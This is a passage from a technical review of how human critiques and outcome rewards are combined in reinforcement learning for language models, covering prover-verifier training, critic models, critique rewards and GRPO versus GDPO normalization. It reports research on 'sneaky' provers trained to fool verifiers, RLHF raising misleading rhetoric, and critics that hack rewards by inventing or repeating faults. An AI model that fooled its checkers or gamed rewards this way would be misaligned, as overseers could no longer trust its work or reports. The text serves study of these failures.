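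In each of several training rounds, a new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones written by sneaky provers from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, even when a comparable model has been trained to fool it.

For the most successful version of the prover's reward, the method subtracts the average verifier score of the batch from each score. In the helpful role, a solution with an above-average score earns the difference if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. With four made-up solutions whose average score is 0.5, this gives:

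| Solution | Verifier score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A reward for correctness alone would be the same for the two correct solutions. This reward is higher for the one that the verifier can recognize as correct. It is also lower for the convincing mistake than for the obvious one, whereas in a weighted sum a high score from a fooled judge always increases an output's reward.

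Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. One reason may be that the method penalizes some correct solutions for being unconvincing, as the table shows.

When the verifier was about ten times smaller than in the main experiments, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They also say that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

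Training a prover only to raise the verifier's score could produce mostly wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Kirchner and colleagues tested this in separate attacks, training provers simply to be convincing. They counted an attack as successful once less than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and some verifiers remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Training for correctness alone could produce right answers that people struggled to check. The combined reward gave the best balance between correctness and ease of checking.

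This is some evidence that judgement and outcome rewards can support each other, but the judge in training was a model, and people only evaluated the results. The method also needs known correct answers, which the researchers had for every problem. The same training also produced a sneaky prover whose mistakes became subtler each round. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although that comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

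### Readable work and useful critiques

Readability probably matters even more for critiques than for approvals. A reviewer can approve or reject a program by running a few tests, without understanding it. To write "the loop skips the last item", the reviewer has to find the loop and follow it. If training makes the code hard to follow, the reviewer may still be able to report that a test failed, but not explain the fault. The developers could have learned about the failure from the test itself.

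Developers could reward readability separately, for example with a term for short functions or clear explanations. But that term would be another proxy, and a model could learn to divide a program into tidy pieces that are no easier to understand. An advantage of Kirchner and colleagues' approach is that the reward depends on whether a reader can tell correct work from wrong work, without prescribing how readable work should look.

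### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly asked people other questions or used language models in place of people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies in which participants rated how predictable and understandable reasoning traces were. These traces are the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Participants rated traces from DeepSeek's R1, a model trained largely with outcome rewards, lower than summaries of those traces, and they rated correct traces generated by an algorithm highest. This agrees with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that such reasoning can be hard to read. But the ratings don't show whether people could find mistakes in the reasoning, and the studies didn't compare R1 with the same model before reward training.

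*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test set called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading use of true statements all became more common. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, approval rose but quality did not improve. However, satisfaction ratings don't measure how often evaluators mistake false answers for true ones.

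Several recent papers measure legibility with models as the readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger one's unfinished reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), which studies training with automatically checked rewards, has models predict the final answer from a reasoning trace that stops early. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a small OpenAI model to check traces for concrete steps and explicit calculations.

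These tests are much cheaper than hiring people, and there is some reason to trust them. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions that were easier for small verifiers to check were also easier for people to check, but they showed this only for grade-school maths. A model can read a 10,000-word trace in seconds without getting tired or bored, so it may miss problems that make the trace useless to a reviewer with five minutes.

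### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments compared a model trained on both human critiques and an outcome reward with models trained on each alone. Wen and colleagues compared a weak outcome reward with a strong one in programming, and two kinds of learned human judgement in question answering. Kirchner and colleagues compared an outcome reward alone with the same reward plus a verifier's score. Both teams had people judge the finished models, so similar studies that include a model trained on both critiques and an outcome reward seem feasible.

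Wen and colleagues also asked their judges to explain each verdict in writing. They used these explanations to understand how the models misled people, but didn't train on them or measure their accuracy. They suggest that finer-grained feedback might remain more reliable than verdicts of correct or incorrect. This is plausible for the tangled programs that passed all of a judge's tests, because a judge who wrongly approved one could still have truthfully written that its nested loops were too hard to follow.

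## Do critiques stay accurate when they are scored by outcomes?

The judges in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their own explanations, but developers also train language models to write critiques. Developers use some of these models to help human judges, who can usually confirm a fault more easily than they can find it. They also use models in place of human judges, because a training run can produce far more outputs than people could read.

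A critic also needs a training signal. The easiest to provide is an outcome reward for its verdict, for example 1 if it calls a wrong program wrong. This reward doesn't depend on the rest of the critique, including any reasons the critic gives.

### Critics that help people find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to imitate human critiques of short summaries, without an outcome reward. Labelers found about 50% more faults in summaries when they could consult eight model-written critiques than when they worked alone.

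Labelers who see eight suggestions might also accept some bad ones. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the others.

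Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. The models seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A reward for correct verdicts could therefore improve a critic's judgement without improving its explanations.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of each altered program.

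The contractors therefore already knew about at least one bug in most of the programs. They agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. This suggests that developers can also combine known outcomes with human feedback by telling people the outcome before they judge, rather than adding the two as rewards.

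On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers did, even though they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. But it invented faults more often. In general, critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false or trivial problems.

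The researchers could adjust this balance when using the critic. For each program they searched over 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

reward model score + length weight × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length weight of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a weight of 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. A higher weight therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments got a better balance than CriticGPT could achieve alone, catching about as many problems and reporting fewer imaginary ones.

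CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of flawless-rated answers. This comparison probably makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

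### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a critic reviews the function that drops customers with no e-mail address and writes, "The loop skips the last customer, so this program is wrong." The loop is fine, but the program is wrong for a different reason, so the verdict matches the result of a thorough test suite and the critic gets a reward of 1. A critique that correctly identified the empty e-mail field as the problem would get the same reward.

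Suppose a GRPO group contains four critiques of this program. One names the real fault, two invent a fault, and one calls the program correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the first three critiques each have an advantage of about +0.58 and the last has −1.73, which means training reinforces each invented fault as strongly as the real one.

An inaccurate explanation may not matter much to a developer who uses only the critic's verdicts, at least until the critic is used on programs where its guesses are no longer reliable. It matters more when it leads a reviewer to spend ten minutes studying a working loop, or a model to rewrite that loop.

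*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in a model trained to grade mathematical proofs. The model could get full reward for grading a flawed proof if it predicted the right score, even if the problems it reported didn't exist. The remedy was to train a second model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and to use its judgement in training the grader.

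### How often the reasons are wrong

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from Alibaba, measured the problem in generative reward models. These models read two answers to a prompt, write a critique of both and then choose the better one. Developers usually train them on whether the choice matches a human preference. The outcome reward is therefore human feedback compressed to at most one bit, the choice between two answers.

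In one of the paper's examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. A human reviewer preferred the first because the second contained inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model also chose the first, but its critique described both answers as factually correct and the first as better structured.

Wang and colleagues compared model critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of preferences and written critiques. When a model's verdict was right, its critique was still unsound 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1-7B, a small reward model trained on outcomes. The paper summarises the range as 20–30%, but two of these three figures are higher. When the verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always unsound too.

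On mathematics problems, the same models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A guess is unlikely to be right when the answer could be any number, but it is right half the time when the task is to pick the better of two answers. Developers of maths datasets often remove multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten this way.

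The percentages depend on what counts as unsound. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro measure how closely each critique resembled the human one, so a good reason that the human reviewer didn't mention could count as a flaw. They tested several such measures against their own labels for 49 critiques. Gemini's comparison of the main arguments agreed with 92% of the labels, which is good, but with four errors in 49, the true rates could differ from the reported ones by several percentage points.

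The same test shows how much information the human critiques contained. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, agreed with 49% of the labels when it had to decide by itself whether a critique was correct, and with 86% when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang and colleagues added this comparison to the reward. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates an F1 score:

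F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match human ones, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the model also made. Suppose the human made two arguments. A model critique with four arguments, including both of these, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. If it has eight arguments, still including both, its F1 score falls to 0.4. An F1 score above 0.5 gives a critique reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. The total reward is

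- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ × critique reward if the verdict is right,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

A critique earns no critique reward if its verdict is wrong. Such a critique is nearly always unsound, so a high score for similarity to a human critique is probably a mistake. When the researchers removed this rule, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.8%. The critiques also stopped becoming more similar to human ones, and the similarity sometimes declined in later stages.

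*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a February paper on the same problem, multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. Its score for the reasons is higher when the matching ones come first. For a single human reason, a critique gets 1 for listing it first and 0.5 for listing it second. Applied to the faulty customer-list program, with λ at 1 and reasons that either match fully or not at all, the rules give these rewards:

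| Critique | Verdict only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault, says "wrong" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Invents a fault, says "wrong" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the real fault, says "correct" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault, says "correct" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier group of four, the sum reduces the advantage of the two invented faults from +0.58 to zero, and the product reduces it to −0.58. With the sum, training starts to discourage invented faults once most verdicts are right. The product discourages them from the start, but it also gives no reward to a critic that reaches the right verdict through a sound reason the human reviewer overlooked, so the sum is safer when the human critiques are incomplete.

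In mathematics, experts can sometimes provide a fuller list of errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) rewards a proof checker for naming errors that match expert annotations. It instructs the grading model not to judge the proof independently, and not to penalize the checker for naming further problems after the first fatal error, where the experts' list may be incomplete.

Scoring critiques by comparing them with human ones doesn't prevent reward hacking. Wang and colleagues first used recall alone, and the model learned to write too many criticisms because extra ones couldn't lower its score. When they used F1, the model eventually began repeating the same criticism. Its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse, until the researchers told the grading model to check for repetition first.

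### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set came with human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the total reward from the prompt, the two answers and the model's critique. When a verdict is right but there is no human critique, the reward becomes

1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

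A wrong verdict still gets 0. MetaRM therefore supplies only the bonus for good reasons and can't override the known preference.

As the critic trains, its critiques change and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update the MetaRM at every step, using new critiques that can be compared with human ones, before it scores the rest. In an experiment where half the data had human critiques, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Using a critique reward for one half and only an outcome reward for the other did worse than using outcome rewards throughout, possibly because the two halves gave conflicting signals.

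MetaRM still benefited from the known preferences. When the researchers used only its score for the data without human critiques, a small Qwen model did about as well as before (55.8% against 55.5%), but a Llama model fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and from 52.0% to 35.6% on one benchmark.

### What the human critiques added

With the same training data and settings, the 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it, and it improved on all seven benchmarks. This is the fairest test of the critique reward, because the model's larger margins over other published models partly reflect different training data. Several models of similar size that give only a score, with no critique, did better, with averages of up to 68.7%, so a developer who wants only verdicts may not need critiques.

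The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models to select programs. A small model wrote several programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding test, and the reward model chose one. The figures are percentages of correct programs:

| Programs to choose from | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
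| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

With verdict-only training, results got slightly worse as the number of answers to choose from grew, which resembles the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. On maths problems, both reward models helped, and the gap between them at eight answers was only 1.6 points.

In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers under instructions to change only what the critiques called for. The rewritten programs were correct 87.2% of the time with critiques from the model trained on both rewards, and 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only model. This is good evidence that the critiques improved as well as the choices.

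The verdict-only model also used fewer different adjectives and verbs in its HelpSteer3 critiques, 1,633 compared with the other model's 4,436. It relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" less often. General praise can accompany almost any choice, so a reader learns little from it about a particular answer.

These results suggest that human critiques contain useful information beyond a preference label. They don't show that an outcome reward makes people write less accurate critiques, because the critiques were collected before training began.

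### Rewarding the revision

Developers can also score a critique by the result of following it. Critique-GRPO uses critiques to train the policy, whereas *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the critic and keeps the answering model fixed. The answering model solves a maths problem, the critic judges and comments on the solution, and the answering model revises it.

The researchers distinguish two abilities. Discriminability is how well the critic tells right solutions from wrong ones. Helpfulness is how well its comments lead to a better revision. They first tried three rewards that depended only on the solutions and ignored the critic's verdict:

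- 1 if the revised solution is correct, and 0 otherwise
- the revised solution's correctness minus the original's
- 1 for turning a wrong solution into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 otherwise

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It spoiled fewer right solutions but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it repaired more wrong solutions but also spoiled more right ones. In each case, its verdicts became more accurate for either right or wrong solutions and less accurate for the other kind.

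The way the rewards are calculated may explain this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the small answering model was right about 66% of the time without a critic. If a critic approves everything and the model leaves its solutions alone, the first reward still averages about 0.66, even though the critic has judged nothing. Under the third reward, the critic loses at most 0.2 for wrongly criticising a correct solution but earns 1 for repairing a wrong one, which encourages it to object too often.

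Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revisions, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. They compared versions of this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using two maths datasets, MATH and AQuA (percentages):

| Critic's training | MATH: revised solutions correct | MATH: verdicts correct | AQuA: revised solutions correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
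|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, revision reward only | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both stages in full | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

Without a critic, the model solved 36.9% of the MATH problems and 50.0% of the AQuA problems. The AQuA results show most clearly how an added outcome reward can damage a critic. After the first stage, 68.2% of the critic's verdicts were correct. Further training on revisions alone reduced this to 61.6% and made the revised solutions slightly worse. With the verdict reward and the drift penalty, both improved.

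The full method also improved accuracy on new datasets, though sometimes only slightly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method. On the harder TheoremQA, it scored 21.4%, compared with 21.1%.

However, the first stage has the weakness described in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because an invented error earns full reward if the verdict is right. The second stage checks the critic's reasons only indirectly, through the revision. Suppose the critic wrongly blames the loop in the customer-list program. The revision fails if the answering model changes only the loop, but if the model notices the empty e-mail field by itself, the critic gets credit for useless advice. Measures of verdicts and revisions can't show how often this happens.

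### Feedback with no outcome to check

Short stories have no test suite, so in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth trained three reward models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The models score whether feedback addresses the story's biggest problem (priority), fits the particular story (specificity), and would improve the story if followed (actionability). The total reward was the average of the three scores.

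Stahl and colleagues trained Gemma, an open Google model, on this total and on each term separately. Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. They compared the untrained model with two trained versions (and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got an overall rating of 3.19):

| Training reward | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
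| None | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| All three terms | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Adding reward terms for specificity and priority to the one for actionability made the feedback worse, even on the qualities the added terms were meant to measure. Training on all three terms raised the reward model's priority score from 0.67 to 0.93 on one collection of stories and by about 0.16 on the other two, but human ratings for priority hardly changed. The priority model was also the least accurate of the three. Its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity, so part of the increase may have come from exploiting its mistakes. The version trained on priority alone got the highest priority scores, but language-model judges ranked it last of eight versions on two of the three collections.

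The five raters agreed only modestly, as one might expect with stories, so small differences between versions mean little. The reward also has no separate term for whether a criticism is true, and a concrete, easy suggestion can address a problem that the story doesn't have. Stahl and colleagues note that few pieces of feedback got very low ratings, but concede that this doesn't replace checking whether the criticisms are true.

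### When an added term improves a critique

An added reward term is likely to improve critiques if it rewards critics more for identifying real faults than for inventing them. Wang and colleagues' reward does this directly by using human reasons. Rewarding critics for finding bugs that contractors inserted also does this, because it gives people something definite to look for. Rewarding successful revisions is less reliable, because the model making the revision may succeed without the critic's help.

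If a critique gets the same extra reward whether the fault it names is real or invented, adding that reward can make verdicts more accurate while the explanations become generic or false. Developers can test for this before training by replacing the real fault in a critique with an invented one, keeping the verdict the same, and checking whether the reward falls.

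## How much of each signal survives when rewards are summed?

Even if the reviewers judge every program correctly, their feedback can have little effect on the model, because training usually adds each review to a test result and compares only the totals.

### Different outputs with the same total

Suppose a review and a test result are each scored 0 or 1 and added with equal weights. Program A gets a good review but fails its tests, while program B passes its tests but gets a bad review. Both total 1, so they get the same advantage whatever else is in the group. If the group contains only these two programs, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

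Giving the tests twice the weight separates A from B but makes other pairs tie. A program with a review score of 0.9 that passes 30% of its tests totals 1.5, and so does one with a review score of 0.5 that passes 50%.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on training models to describe images, prove that no choice of weights avoids this. Take a group of at least three outputs and hold the rewards of all but one fixed. The remaining output has the total

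s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The group's mean and standard deviation now depend on this output's rewards only through s, and so does the output's advantage, so every combination of rewards with the same s leads to the same update. These combinations lie on a straight line when there are two rewards and on a plane when there are three.

The tie between A and B is appropriate if the developers think a good review is worth exactly as much as a passed test. But most weights are rough guesses, and the total doesn't show which of the two faults a program has.

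GRPO also discards the size of a difference. In a group of two with totals 0 and 1, the advantages are −1 and +1. With totals 0 and 2 they are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. (Liu and colleagues get ±0.71 in their version of this example because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) In the second group, one program beats the other on both the review and the tests, but the update is no stronger than if the reviews had been identical, so an accurate review that agrees with the tests has no effect here.

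### Feedback with a small range

Reviewers often avoid extreme marks, while a test result is all or nothing. Suppose half of the programs pass, which gives the test result a standard deviation of 0.5, and the review scores mostly fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated and equally weighted, their variances add up:

feedback's share = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.01 / 0.26 ≈ 4%

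The advantage is the total reward rescaled, so feedback also supplies about 4% of the variance in the advantages. Developers who thought they were weighting the two signals equally have given the tests 25 times as much influence by this measure. They would have to multiply the feedback weight by five to give the two signals equal influence.

The share also changes during training when nobody touches the weights. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as the model improves:

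| Pass rate | Standard deviation of test result | Feedback's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, the relevant pass rate is the one for that prompt.

A developer could still recover the feedback from the total. If review scores always fall between 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.7 can only mean a passed test and a score of 0.7. But the update barely responds to the review score. In the case of programs A and B, by contrast, nobody could tell from a total of 1 which program it belonged to.

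### Normalizing each reward before adding

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed changing the order of these operations. Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalize the results again across the whole batch, so that the updates don't grow as developers add more rewards.

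For groups of two, with equal weights and before the third step, this gives:

| Rewards of the two outputs | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

An output that wins on both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. The third step divides the advantages in both groups by the same number, so it keeps this ratio.

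GDPO also fixes the imbalance in variance. After the first step, the review scores and the test results have the same standard deviation, so each supplies half of the variance if they are uncorrelated and equally weighted. Unlike GRPO, GDPO applies the weights after normalizing within each group, so a weight of 0.01 on the review scores keeps their influence small even when all the programs for a prompt pass.

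The last row of the table shows that GDPO doesn't separate programs A and B. If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every output in a group, one falls by as much as the other rises, so their normalized values cancel. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero in the paper's three-output example, where the rewards are (1, 1, 0) on one measure and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues say they are non-zero.

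In a group where the totals differ, GDPO can separate A from B, though not necessarily for a reason the developers would endorse. Suppose a group contains A, B, a second program like A, and one that fails its tests and gets a bad review. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, about +0.58. GDPO gives B about +0.73, and gives A and the program like it about +0.42 each. B gets more because only one of the four programs passed its tests, while two got good reviews, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rarer success more weight.

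The proof in *BalCapRL* has a similar limit. Ye and colleagues show that combinations of rewards with the same sum generally get different advantages when each reward is normalized separately, as in GDPO. But GDPO also gives each output a single number, so some different combinations must still get the same one. Where GDPO does distinguish combinations that GRPO treats as equal, the difference can be small. For example, if the group's other two outputs have rewards of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), as in the paper's illustration, GRPO gives a third output an advantage of 1.37 whether its rewards are (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9). GDPO gives 0.34 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

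Normalizing each reward separately can also amplify noise. If two reviewers' scores for two equally good programs are 0.80 and 0.81, normalization turns them into −1 and +1, just as it would 0.1 and 0.9. It can likewise amplify a reward that nearly every output already earns. When one output in sixteen gets the format wrong and half of the answers are right, formatting supplies about 19% of the variance of a plain sum, but 50% after separate normalization. When every output has perfect formatting, subtracting the mean removes the format reward entirely. These calculations cast doubt on one reason that Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) give for proposing the same kind of separate normalization in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* They argue that a reward for correct formatting soon reaches its maximum and then dilutes the reward for accuracy.

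### What GDPO gained in experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and formatting by 0.6.

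They also tried a simpler fix, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 (advantages of ±0.5) from totals of 0 and 2 (±1), but the smaller model trained this way got the format right 0% of the time. In Wang's household-task experiment, removing the same division had fixed the training. The results may differ because the division magnifies small differences whenever the large reward is the same for the whole group. That ruined training when the small term rewarded predictable situations, but it may have been how the tool-calling model learned its format.

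In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. These results are for the AIME competition, as percentages of correct answers and of answers over the limit:

| Model | Before training: correct / too long | GRPO: correct / too long | GDPO: correct / too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
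| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but accuracy still ended below where it started. With either method, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. Across all three models and five maths tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and more correct answers in ten. GRPO was more accurate in four, by less than a point each time.

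A third experiment, on programming, began with rewards for passing tests and for brevity. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four sets of problems. The researchers then added a reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO's programs had fewer bugs than before, but their pass rates fell on all four sets, including from 71.2% to 69.4% on Codeforces problems and from 48.4% to 45.1% on a set called TACO.

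Some loss of this kind is expected because each new term takes a share of the update. With equal weights, feedback supplies half of the variance when it is added to one uncorrelated reward, a third with two, and a tenth with nine. Feedback's share falls faster if the added terms measure the same thing. For example, if developers add two rewards that always agree, such as two versions of the same test suite, the pair has a variance of 4 and the feedback has a variance of 1, so feedback supplies 20% of the total. OpenAI described a similar weakening of its main reward signal in ChatGPT in April 2025, which the next section covers.

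### Experiments that changed only the order

The comparisons between GDPO and GRPO in tool calling and mathematics suggest that it matters whether rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. Two later papers also isolate the effect of this order.

Ye and colleagues trained a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write detailed image captions. Its three rewards were for making true claims that a person could point to in the picture, for covering what a reference caption mentions, and for good writing. They then trained it again with the same three rewards, but added them before normalizing. The tests measure accuracy and completeness (DCScore), how well the caption alone answers questions about the picture (CaptionQA), and comparisons with other models' captions (CapArena):

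| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Rewards normalized separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |

Adding first made the model worse than no training at all. Its captions also shrank, to about half the length of those from the other trained model. It may have learned to avoid false claims by making fewer claims, which would mean that the reward for truth had drowned out the one for coverage. (The CapArena score seems noisy, since the paper gives −19.0 elsewhere for what appear to be the same settings.)

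Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues give the clearest explanation of such a failure in *Two is better than one* (May 2026). They trained language models on mathematics without known answers, using two rewards calculated from the model's own outputs. The first depends on how many of seven attempts at a problem reach the same answer. The second, called self-certainty, is higher when the model is more confident about each next word. In one comparison, they kept the data, settings and random seeds the same and changed only when the normalization took place.

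With separate normalization, Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked at 73.0% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and still scored 67.2% after 280 steps. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, it peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Adding the rewards first also made self-certainty's effect on the model's word probabilities 10 to 20 times as strong as agreement's, although both rewards had the same weight. With separate normalization, the two effects were similar in size.

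The same arithmetic applies to the narrow review scores, but this case is more extreme. If one reward's standard deviation is ten times the other's and the two are uncorrelated, the less variable reward contributes about 1% of the sum's variance. The measurement is fairly convincing evidence that dilution caused the decline, even though each version was run only once.

### Paying a reward only within limits

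Normalization keeps a reward's signal from disappearing when rewards are summed, but training can still improve one reward at the expense of another. In their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to prioritize correct answers by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a competition problem. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

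Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under this condition, GDPO raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME score from 55.4% to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers too long. GRPO lowered the score to 53.3%, with 29.2% too long.

This kind of condition would also give programs A and B different rewards. If a good review counts only when the program passes its tests, A gets 0 and B gets 1. But reviews of failing programs would then have no effect on training. On a task where nine out of ten programs fail, that is 90% of the reviews, including any comment that a failing program was nearly right.

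Developers can instead set a range for each term. An early version for language models is *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), who studied policies trained on several reward models at once. For each reward model there is a point beyond which higher scores go with worse output. Their method tries to keep each score from going past its point, and it does so with weights that change during training. In a simple version of this idea, the update for each weight is

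new weight = old weight + step size × (target score − current average score)

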